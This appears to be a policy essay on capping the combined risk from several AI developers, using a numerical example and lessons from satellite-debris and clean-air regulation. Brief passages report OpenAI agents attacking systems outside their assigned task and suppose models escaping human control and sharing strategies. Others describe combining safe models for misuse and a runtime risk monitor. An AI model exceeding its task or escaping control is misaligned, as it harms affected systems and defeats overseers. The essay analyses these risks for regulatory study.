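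In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose limiting how independently an AI system acts. They break agency down into how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it works without human oversight and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would measure these properties from the model's internal activity and adjust them directly. Regulators could then set a maximum for each agent, like an emission standard. Boddy and Joseph say the method still needs empirical testing. Even if it worked, it wouldn't limit the number of agents. It would also do little about a criminal who asks a fairly passive model for malware and runs the attack himself.

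Regulators could instead cap the number of users or deployments, but some carry more risk than others. The four incumbents in the example have 700 million users. Under a cap of 800 million, E could enter with its 100 million users, and the total risk would be 1.05%. If C added those 100 million users instead, at its present risk per user, the total would be 1.25%. The user count would be the same, but C would have added three times as much risk as E.

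### Limits on speed

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and weren't yet calling for a slower pace.

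Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

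These proposals concern a shared speed, whereas a risk cap limits how high the total may go. Suppose advancing capabilities add 0.20 percentage points a year to the example's total of 0.95%. The total passes the cap after three months, or after six months at half the speed. If slowing down had no other effect, a limit on speed would only delay the breach.

Amodei's argument depends on how people use the time gained by slowing down. Suppose better safeguards remove 0.10 points of risk a year, however fast capabilities advance. At full speed the total still rises by 0.10 a year, but at half speed it stays level. Slowing down can therefore keep the total under a cap if safety work continues at the same rate. Much of this benefit disappears if safety work also slows because researchers need the newest models to study.

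The two kinds of limit also treat newcomers differently. If E's model is no more capable than A's, E doesn't move the frontier, so a limit on the frontier's speed gives no reason to refuse it, even though E still adds 0.10 to the total. But if the regulator limited how fast each company could improve, a company that started behind would find it hard to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. A shared speed limit that preserved every company's position would suit the leader, even if the leader's concern is genuine.

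People also disagree about what should slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. This is closer to a risk cap that counts deployments, because an unreleased model would use up none of it. But such a cap would miss the harm models can cause during testing. Amodei gave the example of a group of OpenAI agents that attacked systems outside their assigned task.

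### Open weights

A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded. A regulator that later wants to reduce the total risk may find that no one can remove the part that comes from those copies.

Suppose C closes down. If C ran its own service, the total falls by C's 0.15% to 0.80%, and E fits under the limit with 0.10% to spare. But if C had published its weights and people went on using them in the same way, the total would stay at 0.95%, and the regulator would refuse E because of a company that no longer exists.

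A model's yearly contribution to the total risk may change after its weights are published. It could fall as defenders fix the weaknesses that the model can exploit, or as attackers move to better models. It could also rise if people remove the safeguards or build better tools around the model. If a model contributes 0.10% in its first year and a fifth less each year after that, its yearly contributions eventually add up to 0.50%. A regulator that looked only at the first year would count the same risk for this model as for one that its developer withdraws after twelve months.

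One response is to estimate before publication how much risk a model is likely to add in each future year, and to approve its release only if every year has room under the cap. This would make open release harder to approve, which would disadvantage researchers and small companies that rely on published models. A ban on open release would go further, but Anthropic has said that it never advocated one, as Willison noted on his blog. Without a ban, a cap needs some way to record the risk from published models, which nobody can withdraw.

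### Developers abroad

Harm from AI can occur anywhere, because companies offer their services worldwide. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a risk threshold may need to cover harm in every country. But a national regulator has limited power outside its own country.

Suppose B is based abroad and ignores the regulator. If the regulator counts only A, C and D, their total is 0.65% and it can easily admit E, but the actual risk from all five is then 1.05%. If it also counts B, it has to refuse E. If B then grows from 0.30% to 0.40%, the total reaches 1.05% even without E, and the regulator must either accept the breach or make A, C and D cut their combined contribution by 0.05 points to offset B's growth.

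Refusing E may not lower the total, since E could move abroad and offer the same service from there. In response, Belfield proposes using access to advanced chips as leverage. Few companies can make these chips, and under his proposal a country could import them only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would give foreign developers a reason to accept a shared limit, but it would work less well on those that already have enough chips or don't need the best ones.

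Political agreement may be harder to obtain than chips. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both governments were responding to a limit on speed, and they might well be no happier with a cap on how much more risk their companies could add.

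### The margin for error

Since the estimates could be wrong, a regulator would want to stop below the true limit. The EU Code of Practice already requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether its own model's risk is acceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, this margin, which companies often leave out, should allow for later improvements in the model's capabilities, tests that miss some of what it can do, and safeguards that people circumvent.

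The size of the margin depends on how far the true total could exceed the estimate. As a rough guide, the 95% confidence interval for the 21.0% estimate in Saeri and colleagues' survey runs up to 27.5%, which is 31% higher. This interval reflects only uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, so the experts as a group could be wrong by much more. But even if the true total could be only 31% above the estimate, the regulator would have to stop at an estimated total of about 0.76% to keep the true total below 1.00%.

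If the regulator had used that working limit from the start, it would have admitted A and B, at 0.70%, and refused C, D and E. If it introduces the margin only after all four incumbents have permits, and leaves those permits alone, E bears the whole burden. Under the original cap, someone else had to cut 0.05 percentage points before E could be admitted. The required cut is now 0.29 points, although nothing about E has changed.

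Better evidence would allow a smaller margin, but it would have to be very good. Even a 5% error lowers the working limit to about 0.95%, which leaves almost no headroom in the example. A newcomer may also face a larger margin than the incumbents because it has no record of use. If the regulator raised E's estimate by half for this reason, it would count E's risk as 0.15% and D's as 0.10%, even if the two were equally dangerous.

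Koessler and colleagues describe the underlying choice as one between accepting too much risk and turning away something safe enough. The incumbents hold much of the evidence that could make both errors less likely, such as records of attempted misuse. If their own permits are secure, they have little reason to share it, because doing so could shrink the large margin that keeps E out.

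## Adding up the contributions of different developers

Even if every incumbent shared its evidence, the regulator would still have to combine several estimates into one total. The five-developer example simply adds them, which gives 1.05% once E joins. The right way to combine the estimates depends on how the developers' risks are related. Under some assumptions E would fit under the cap, and under others the four incumbents would already have exceeded it.

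### Independent risks

Two risks are independent if one harm occurring tells you nothing about whether the other will. To find the chance of at least one harm, the regulator first works out the chance of none. A has a 99.60% chance of getting through the year without contributing to a major attack. B has 99.70%, C has 99.85%, and D and E have 99.90% each. Multiplying the five gives 98.954%, so the chance of at least one attack is 1.046%. If developer *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the general formula is

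*P* = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Simple addition slightly overstates the total risk because it counts a year twice if two developers' models each lead to an attack. Such years are so rare here that the correction is only 0.004 percentage points. The incumbents' total is 0.947% instead of 0.95%, and E still doesn't fit within the limit.

The correction is much larger when the risks are large. One participant in an online debate about marginal risk imagined three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone and only a 10% chance of making it safe enough that it wouldn't. The first developer to build one decides the outcome, because a safe superintelligence would stop later, unsafe ones.

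| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds it (%) | Chance of catastrophe (%) | Added by the last developer (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0 | 72.00 | 72.00 |
| 2 | 96.0 | 86.40 | 14.40 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 89.28 | 2.88 |

The third developer adds only 2.88 points, about a thirtieth of the total, even though it is exactly as dangerous as the other two. This makes it hard to divide the total risk among them. If the regulator assigns each developer the risk that would disappear without it, the three shares add up to 8.64 points, leaving the other 80.64 unassigned. If it assigns risk in order of arrival, the first developer is responsible for 72 points and the third for 2.88. Equal shares would be 29.76 points each, which at least treats identical developers alike.

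The example was an objection to the rough estimate that one developer among three to ten should account for a third to a tenth of the risk. The participant who had made that estimate conceded that it was too naive but said it works better when risks are small. The arithmetic supports this. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the system instead of 80%, the third developer would add 0.88 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the 2.67% total.

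The example also assumes that a third developer doesn't change what the first two do. More competition might encourage all of them to take risks, a possibility mentioned in a footnote to the rough estimate. If the third developer's arrival lowered everyone's chance of building a safe system from 10% to 5%, the total would be 94.24%, and the third would add 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88.

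### Causes that developers share

AI developers use similar methods, so their failures may not be independent. For example, if they all hired the same contractor to test their models, one mistake in the contractor's methods could leave the same weakness in every model. A technique for getting past one company's safeguards may also work against the others' safeguards.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone discovers a flaw in all five developers' safeguards. In such a year, A's risk rises to 20%, B's to 15%, C's to 7.5%, and D's and E's to 5% each. In every other year, their risks are about half their usual figures, so each developer's average contribution stays the same.

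The chance of at least one attack falls from 1.046% to about 0.956%, because more of the attacks now happen in the same years, so E would fit under the cap. But the chance of two or more attacks in one year rises about twentyfold, from 0.004% to about 0.086%. Several major attacks at once could easily do more damage than the same number spread over several years, since the same people would have to respond to all of them.

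A cap on the chance of at least one attack misses this, because it counts five attacks the same as one. It also slightly favors a newcomer that shares the incumbents' weaknesses. In this example, E adds about 0.08 points to the chance of at least one attack if it has the common flaw, and 0.10 if it has the same average risk from unrelated causes.

The regulator could avoid this by capping the expected number of attacks. The total is the sum of the developers' expected numbers, whether or not their risks are independent, as long as no attack counts against two developers. That total is 1.05 attacks per hundred years in both cases, so the regulator would refuse E in both. The regulator would still need a separate rule about several attacks at once.

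### Attackers who can choose between models

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack usually needs only one model that will give it. Two models are *substitutes* if an attacker can use either equally well. If C and D are equally weak, and attackers who would use either one account for 0.20% of risk a year, the ledger might assign 0.10% to each. But if C closes, those attackers go to D and the total stays the same. The entry for C correctly records who used it but greatly overstates how much risk the regulator would remove by shutting C down.

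The same reasoning is behind the policies that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same:

- **Awareness.** Attackers know that the competitor's weaker model exists and can help them.
- **Low switching costs.** They can move to it without much trouble.
- **No complementarities.** They gain nothing by using the two models together.

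Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable. Attackers may use a famous model because they don't know a more helpful one exists, so weakening the famous model's safeguards makes them more likely to succeed. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from an online service to an open model can be harder because the attacker has to set up the model and find computers to run it.

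Suppose A relaxed its safeguards, and attackers using its model would add 0.50 percentage points to the total risk if there were no other weak model. Of these attackers, 80% know about C's model, and three-quarters of those could easily switch to it. So 60% of the attackers would have succeeded with C's model anyway, but the other 40% need A's. The change therefore adds 0.20 points and raises the incumbents' total from 0.95% to 1.15%. For A's change to fit within the 0.05 points of headroom, at least 90% of the attackers would have to know about C's model and be able to use it.

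An assessor would need to find out what attackers know and how they choose between models, and can't learn this from testing the models alone. Records of attempted misuse would help, but each company sees only the attempts on its own service. If A turns someone away, it can't tell whether they gave up or went to C.

### Models used together

Williams and colleagues consider the third condition unlikely to hold. They cite a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, which argues that models with different strengths can do more harm together than any one alone. For example, an attacker might ask a capable, well-protected model for difficult but harmless-looking code, then have a weaker model with few safeguards turn it into part of an attack. Both developers could test their own models and miss the danger.

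*Complements* like these make the total higher than the sum of the separate risks and make it grow faster as developers join. Four developers form six pairs and five form ten, so E's arrival creates four new pairs. If each pair adds 0.01 points through combined use, the incumbents are at 1.01%, slightly over the cap, and E would raise the total to 1.15%.

E's arrival now raises the total risk by 0.14 points. Its model used alone adds 0.10, and the other 0.04 comes from pairing it with incumbents' models. The regulator could count the whole increase against E, but the pairs also depend on the incumbents' models. If the two developers in each pair split the extra risk equally, E's entry is 0.12 points and each incumbent's rises by 0.005. The incumbents may object to their entries rising when they haven't changed anything, but counting the whole increase against E would give them another advantage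 for having arrived first.

Combinations could matter even more if AI systems act against their developers' wishes. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, which roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. If several escaped, they might share code and strategies, and so become harder to control than any one alone. No one has the data to quantify this interaction, so anyone who leaves it out of a ledger should at least say so.

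### Where the newcomer's users come from

Williams and colleagues note that accidents such as dangerous health advice are likely to increase with the number of users. A second carelessly built model gives the first one's users another way to come to harm, and it may also reach people who had never used the first.

For this kind of risk, the effect of E's arrival depends on where its 100 million users come from. The 1.05% total assumes that all of them are new. The other possibilities look quite different if each developer's risk rises and falls in proportion to its users:

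| Source of E's users | Change at the incumbents (points) | New total (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All are new | 0.00 | 1.05 |
| All leave A | −0.10 | 0.95 |
| All leave B | −0.15 | 0.90 |
| Half leave C and half leave D | −0.25 | 0.80 |

E would fit under the cap if at least half of its users came from A and the rest were new. If the existing users came from B instead, a third would be enough. In the last case, E would take all the users of the two developers with the highest risk per user, and refusing E would leave the total 0.15 points higher than admitting it would.

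This example should be treated with some caution, because people can use two services at once and an incumbent that loses customers may weaken its safeguards to win them back. Attackers are also a tiny minority and don't necessarily move with ordinary users, so E could take half of B's customers and none of its attackers. But the example shows that a developer's contribution can differ from its effect on the total, even when the assessor has measured the contribution correctly.

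### The limit on satellite collisions

Satellite regulators have had to decide whether to limit the risk from each source or the total risk. A collision can scatter debris that endangers every other satellite nearby, so operators add to a risk they all share. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission licenses commercial satellites because they communicate by radio, and it reviews their plans for avoiding debris.

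The FCC's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020) requires applicants to state, for each satellite outside geostationary orbit, whether the chance that it will hit a large object during its time in orbit is below 0.001. The figure comes from NASA's standard, which defines a large object as one more than 10 centimeters across.

A limit of this kind can allow a very high total risk. If the risks are independent, an operator with 100 satellites, each with a 0.001 chance of a collision, has a 9.5% chance of at least one. With 1,000 satellites, the chance is 63%. Capping the risk of each constellation (an operator's whole group of satellites) would only partly solve this. Ten operators with 100 satellites each would create the same 63% risk, even though none had more than a 9.5% chance.

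Many of these risks are counted as zero, though. The FCC tells applicants to assume that a satellite has no risk of hitting a large object while it can maneuver, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Several commenters on the rule pointed out that this assumes perfectly reliable maneuvering. The FCC kept the assumption as a simplification, but said it wouldn't apply to operators that couldn't maneuver effectively or that did so only when the risk was already too high.

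If an AI regulator made a similar assumption, for example that a model contributes nothing while its safeguards are working, it would leave out small risks that add up across many sources, although contributions would be much easier to record. If a satellite avoids 1,000 dangerous approaches and each maneuver leaves a risk of about three in a million, the total chance of a collision is about 0.3%, three times the limit.

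In 2018 the FCC asked whether it should also assess the collision risk of a constellation as a whole. Commenters disagreed about whether to use such a measure and which one to use. In 2020 the agency deferred the question to a further consultation, whose topics included the total probability of collisions with large objects.

Meanwhile, operators challenged parts of the 2020 rules. Boeing, Planet and Spire wanted the FCC to withdraw its requirements about effective maneuvering until it had defined the term, though they didn't object to the assumption of zero risk. Viasat, OneWeb and Maxar wanted to keep the requirements, arguing that information about maneuvering was useful even without a full definition. Kuiper, Amazon's satellite business, asked for a rule to keep large constellations in separate orbits.

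The agency rejected all these requests in January 2024. The FCC's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2024) kept both the 0.001 figure for each satellite and the assumption of zero risk, and left doubtful cases to individual review. It didn't add a limit for whole constellations, and applicants still reported risk one satellite at a time more than five years after the agency first raised the question.

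This approach helps newcomers, because the FCC doesn't reject a satellite on the ground that earlier ones have used up an allowed total. But the total risk can keep growing. The FCC noted in 2020 that in some low orbits collisions were already producing debris faster than the atmosphere removed it. Applicants also don't have to include in their risk calculations the satellites that other companies are planning, so the first operator in an orbit can report a low risk that becomes out of date as others arrive.

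Large satellite constellations usually avoid some of this interaction by using different altitudes. When two operators plan to use the same altitude, they typically negotiate until at least one moves. AI developers have no obvious equivalent, because their models are all available to the same attackers.

### Why a total can look more precise than it is

*Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* describes another problem with adding up satellite risks. Morris, Hejduk and Newman wrote it for NASA and the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization. Analysts estimate the probability of a collision each time two objects pass close together, then combine these probabilities with the same formula as for independent developers, 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ). For the Hubble Space Telescope, the combined probability for 2021 to 2024 was about 0.012.

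The total is best understood as a degree of belief. Morris and colleagues argue that it doesn't justify concluding that Hubble would have a collision in about 12 of 1,000 repetitions of those years, because each probability depends on an assumption about what was likely before anyone measured the objects' positions. The standard calculation assumes that every possible distance and direction between the objects was equally likely. Analysts may have no reason to prefer one over another, but that doesn't mean they all occur equally often. A different starting assumption would give a different total.

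Morris and colleagues compared these totals with a model that estimates long-run collision rates from the amount of debris in an orbit. The two methods roughly agreed for the satellite NOAA 20, but for ICESat-2 the summed probability was much higher than the model's estimate. So at least one method must be wrong about the long-run rate for ICESat-2, but the comparison doesn't establish which.

They also tested how much maneuvering reduces the risk. For the satellite Terra, the summed probabilities implied that a standard policy of avoiding the most dangerous approaches would eliminate 91% of the risk. But a separate calculation, based on how accurately analysts can track objects, showed that analysts would detect only about 71% of real impending collisions in time. That would leave 29% of the risk instead of 9%, about three times as much. The two methods were much closer for two other satellites,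 giving 46% and 39% for one and 67% and 70% for the other.

AI estimates depend at least as much on starting assumptions. Suppose every assessor takes the number of capable cybercriminals from the same report, and the report gives half the true number. Each developer's estimated contribution will then be about half what it should be, and so will the total. Adding more developers won't cancel the error, since all the estimates are wrong in the same direction.

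Poor tracking can also make a close approach between two satellites look safe. If analysts know very little about where the two objects will be, the probability is spread over a huge area, and only a tiny part of it falls where they would collide. An AI assessor could easily make a similar mistake by recording only the dangerous uses that a company had confirmed. A company that didn't look for misuse would then appear to contribute less risk than one that looked carefully, and the regulator would be rewarding it for not looking.

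### Who could fill in the ledger

Each developer knows its own model and users best, but has an interest in reporting a low risk estimate. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safeguards and appear to lack rigorous ways to evaluate them. Rivals can sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The AI Futures Project proposed giving outside assessors the same access as employees. These assessors would be more credible because they could apply the same method to every developer.

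Any of them would have to estimate several things that no one can observe directly. For D, the calculation might be

10 serious attempts a year × 10% that get past the safeguards × 0.1% that cause a $1 billion attack which wouldn't otherwise have happened = 0.10% a year

The first number could come from records of misuse and police or intelligence reports. Testers could estimate the second by trying to defeat the safeguards. Estimates of the third rely mostly on expert judgment and past attacks, and past attacks may be a poor guide to what newer models make possible. If each number could be too high or too low by a factor of two, D's contribution could be anywhere from 0.0125% to 0.80%. The lower figure would leave plenty of room for E, and the higher one would use four-fifths of the cap.

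Comparisons between developers can be more reliable than the total, but the cap depends on the total. The third number, the attacker's chances after getting help, may be similar for D and E if their models are equally capable. An error in it would then change both risk estimates by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. An assessor might therefore be fairly confident that E is no more dangerous than D without knowing whether the five developers' total risk is 0.5% or 2%.

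Suppose, generously, that assessors have no overall bias and that the typical error in each estimate is a fifth of its value. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is about 0.11 points, twice the amount by which adding E takes the total over the cap. Assuming a normal distribution, there is about a one-in-three chance that the true total for all five developers is within the cap, and about the same chance that the four incumbents already exceed it. The regulator would therefore be refusing E on evidence hardly any stronger than its evidence against the incumbents.

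If all the errors were in the same direction, as they might be when assessors use the same assumptions, the typical error would be 0.21 points. For an excess of 0.05 points to stand out clearly, it would have to be twice the typical error. Each estimate would then have to be accurate to within about 5% if the errors were independent, or 2.4% if they were shared. Nothing in the evidence for D's contribution suggests that assessors could be nearly that accurate.

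A more ambitious proposal is to update the estimates continuously while a system is running. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a monitor that watches an AI system's inputs and outputs. The monitor predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one is, and estimates whether any increase in risk probably comes from the system's data, hardware or model. Each of these components has its own risk budget. If one exceeds its budget, the monitor can change how the system uses it.

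Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that gives doctors information about medicines. It usually answers questions about drug combinations cautiously, but in the example it says confidently, without a source, that no special monitoring is necessary. The monitor had estimated only a 4% chance of such an answer, and it traces the problem to an unreliable data source. It rates the source's risk at 0.977, well above the limit of 0.3, and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can answer so confidently. The predicted rating then falls to 0.02. All these numbers are invented, and Banerjee and Raju report no experiments on real systems.

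A regulator couldn't copy such a rating directly into the ledger. The 0.977 is the estimated probability that a hidden variable in the monitor's model is above zero, which isn't the same as a 97.7% chance of harm. Banerjee and Raju also define risk as the expected amount of harm, whereas the example caps the chance of an attack. A 10% chance of a $1 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss both have an expected cost of $100 million, but under the example's definition, a developer posing the first risk would contribute a hundred times as much as one posing the second.

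The design's mathematical guarantees depend on how often the monitor rates a component as safe when it is over its budget. An error rate below about 0.14% for each component at each check would be enough to give 95% confidence that all three components of one system stay within budget through 12 monthly checks. Extending the same calculation to five developers lowers the rate to about 0.03%. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their guarantees need assumptions like this one, which someone would have to verify for each real system.

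Their three budgets also apply to a single AI system, so the proposal doesn't divide a limit among developers. Banerjee and Raju suggest that several monitors might later exchange their estimates, but they haven't developed or tested this. Without such an exchange, separate monitors at each company would miss much of what makes the total hard to calculate. If an attacker got half of an attack from A's model and the other half from C's, each company's monitor would have only one half to assess, and each half might look harmless.

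## Granting room in order of application: the clean-air increments

Once a regulator has accepted a set of estimates, however rough, it has to decide who may use the room under the cap. The easiest way is to give applicants what they need in the order they apply, until no room is left. American regulators have done roughly this since the 1970s in places where the air is still clean.

The programme began with a lawsuit. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits on common pollutants but did nothing to stop clean areas from getting dirtier within those limits. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued in 1972 and won. EPA issued the first rules in 1974, and Congress wrote a revised version into the Act in 1977. *Alabama Power Company v. Costle* (1980), a decision on the programme's rules by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts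 this history.

### A limit on the increase

The baseline is the concentration of a pollutant in an area when the first company files a complete application to build a large new source of it there. The local ceiling is the baseline plus the increment, which is the fixed rise that the law allows. In an example from Stensvaag, the baseline for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) is 20 micrograms per cubic meter and the increment is 17, so the ceiling is 37. A dirtier area with a baseline of 25 would have a ceiling of 42. The national limits still apply, so an area close to one of them may not be able to use its whole increment.

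The size of the increment depends on the type of area. Large national parks and wilderness areas are in Class I, where almost no growth is possible. Nearly everywhere else is in Class II, and Class III is for places that want more industry. The government's online edition of its regulations, eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, gave these values in July 2026, in micrograms per cubic meter:

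| Pollutant and period | Class I | Class II | Class III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PM2.5, annual average | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| PM2.5, 24 hours | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| PM10, annual average | 4 | 17 | 34 |
| PM10, 24 hours | 8 | 30 | 60 |
| Sulfur dioxide, annual average | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Sulfur dioxide, 24 hours | 5 | 91 | 182 |
| Sulfur dioxide, 3 hours | 25 | 512 | 700 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, annual average | 2.5 | 25 | 50 |

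These limits are strict as written. EPA has said that a predicted increase of 25.1 exceeds an increment of 25 and can't be rounded down, although an area may exceed the 24-hour and 3-hour increments once a year at any one location.

A state that runs out of room can officially get more by moving an area from Class II to Class III, which doubles every increment but one. The governor has to approve the change, and so do local governments representing a majority of the area's residents. According to EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration New Source Review* (2007), no state or tribe had ever done it. That is some evidence that officials dislike voting openly for a higher limit, though it may also mean that few needed one.

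### What a later applicant has to show

Every applicant uses a computer model of how its smoke would spread, to show that its emissions fit within the increment. Later applicants also have to work out how much of the increment is left.

Stensvaag illustrates that calculation with three sources of PM10. An old plant, whose limits the state has relaxed, emits an extra 15 tons a year and uses 2 micrograms of the increment. A newly permitted plant emits 60 tons and uses 7, and small sources together emit 25 tons and use 3. The total is 12, so if these are annual averages in a Class II area, 5 of the 17 micrograms are left. A company whose plant would add 6 can't build it as designed, even though the newly permitted plant adds more.

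The calculation is harder than this suggests, because a plant uses up different amounts of the increment at different places. John Quarles, a lawyer whom Stensvaag quotes, explained in 1979 that if a company wants to build a second plant ten miles downwind of the first, someone has to go back to the first plant's model to see how much of the increment that plant used there. A third plant five miles farther on requires still more calculations. Quarles thought the bookkeeping might become overwhelming.

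The geography also lets applicants look elsewhere, since a plant that doesn't fit under the limit in one place may fit in the next valley. An AI developer doesn't have that option, because if E's model helps with a cyberattack, it adds to the same total wherever E puts its computers.

Sources that need no permit use up room too. Once the first application has set the baseline, growth in traffic, home heating and small factories generally counts against the increment. In 1980 EPA considered a plan to let Oregon's farmers burn more of their fields, and noted that the smoke would use up increment and might limit future wood-burning plants. Alaska could even permit a small source that exceeded the increment, leaving the state to correct the violation afterward. An AI regulator could similarly exempt small developers from permits but still count their risk toward the total. The next large applicant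 would then have less room than if only permitted developers counted.

EPA's procedures protect an applicant's place in line. Once the review has begun, the applicant can revise its calculation if an earlier applicant withdraws and frees some room, but it doesn't have to if other pending applications would use up more room.

EPA's draft manual of 1990 allows a newcomer to get a permit even where the model predicts a violation, if the newcomer's own effect is insignificant at the place and time of the violation. For annual averages in Class II areas, insignificant means no more than 1 microgram per cubic meter, which is between 4% and 6% of the increments for PM10, sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. The same fraction of the cap in the five-developer example would be 0.04% to 0.06% a year, so E, at 0.10%, would be too large to qualify. A developer at 0.04% could get in after the cap was full,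 and so could the next one like it, which would gradually undo the limit if nothing else were done. The manual deals with this by requiring the state to correct the violation through its wider pollution plan.

### First come, first served

The Clean Air Act has no rule for dividing an increment between competing applicants. When EPA settled on order of application in 1978, it warned that this "may not be adequate on a long-term basis" and urged the states to develop alternatives. Stensvaag found in 2006 that the practice still seemed to be in use almost everywhere.

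A Senate committee warned in 1977 that the first new source in an area would "often absorb the entire available air resource" unless the law prevented it. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Nonattainment New Source Review* (1996) quotes the committee's report at length and contains two remedies.

One way to fit more plants under the limit is to make every large new plant use the best available control technology, judged case by case with cost taken into account, so that each takes up less room. This would work very well in the five-developer example. A and E each contribute 0.10% per 100 million users. If B, C and D had needed equally good safeguards to get their permits, B would contribute 0.20% and C and D 0.05% each. The four incumbents would total 0.70%, and E would bring the total to 0.80% without any developer losing users. The calculation assumes that A's safeguards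 would work as well on C's model, which they may not, particularly if C's users are different or its weights are public.

The other remedy is to let the state refuse or scale down a plant that meets the technology standard but would still use up so much of the increment that nothing else could be built. The committee called this strictly a state and local decision.

In *Alabama Power*, environmental groups asked the court to make EPA set aside part of every increment, so that current development wouldn't accidentally push an area over its limit. The D.C. Circuit declined, because Congress had left each state to decide how to manage its growth as long as it stayed within the maximum. EPA could offer the states guidance on allocation. The court also held that EPA could require states to correct violations, if necessary by making existing plants cut back.

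Many states didn't use their discretion to save room for later applicants. Stensvaag writes that states and EPA have often given almost the entire increment to the first applicant. In 1981, EPA approved a relaxed limit in a state's plan after a model predicted that sulfur dioxide would rise by 87.3 of the 91 micrograms allowed over 24 hours, which left about 4% of the increment. The approval wasn't a permit for a new plant, but it had the same effect on the next applicant. In 2001, a fiberglass factory received 23.5 of the 30 micrograms allowed for PM10.

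### A ceiling for each applicant

New York tried to stop any one project from using too much of the increment. Its guidance, quoted in a 1983 state decision, required a project to get clearance from a senior office if it would use more than 25% of the available annual increment or more than 75% of the available short-term increment. A project above either threshold could still go ahead, but only if an official knowingly approved it.

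If the regulator in the example had applied a 25% ceiling from the start, A and B would each have received 0.25% instead of 0.40% and 0.30%. C and D would have received the 0.15% and 0.10% they asked for. The total would be 0.75%, and E would fit with 0.15% to spare.

At their present risk per user, A could serve only 250 million people under the ceiling instead of 400 million, and B about 167 million instead of 200 million. With E included, the five developers would serve about 617 million people, fewer than the four incumbents serve without the ceiling. A could keep all its users by cutting its risk per user by three-eighths, so the ceiling gives it a strong reason to improve its safeguards. But if A can't do that, 150 million people would lose access to one of the two safest services, and some of them may go to C.

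The word "available" in New York's guidance also leaves a question open. It could mean the whole increment, as in the calculation above, or only what remains when a project applies. Under the second reading, each applicant gets up to a quarter of a shrinking amount:

| Developer, in order | Asks for (% a year) | Gets if 25% of the whole cap | Gets if 25% of what remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
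| A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Under the second reading, the room never quite runs out, but later applicants get less and less. E would have to cut its contribution by a fifth, although D, which is just as dangerous, got everything it wanted. The first reading treats D and E alike, but the room can run out. One more developer like E would bring the total to 0.95%, and the regulator would refuse the next. A ceiling of 25% guarantees room for only four developers if each uses its full share.

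New York's limit applied to each project, so a company with two projects could presumably have used twice as much. An AI regulator that set a ceiling for each model would face the same problem. Company A could split its service between two models at 0.20% each and keep its whole 0.40%. To prevent this, the ceiling would have to apply to a company and everything it controls.

EPA used a different kind of ceiling between states, but only when two states disagreed about pollution crossing their border. Neither state could then approve new sources that would use more than half the increment at the state line. This policy prevented one state from using up the increment first, but it took no account of how much industry each state had or wanted. Stensvaag notes that Craig Oren, a law professor who studied the policy in detail, had a low opinion of it.

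The same rule could apply to two countries sharing the 1.00% cap, with 0.50% each. Suppose A and B are in one country, and C, D and E are in the other. If the split is in place from the start, the first country can't admit both A and B, which total 0.70%. The second country can admit all three of its developers, which total 0.35%. But if the countries agree to the split only after the four incumbents have their permits, the first is 0.20 percentage points over its half. The second can still admit E within its half, which raises the combined total to 1.05%, above the cap. An equal split is therefore much easier to adopt before either country has used its share.

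### Counting what a plant emits or what it may emit

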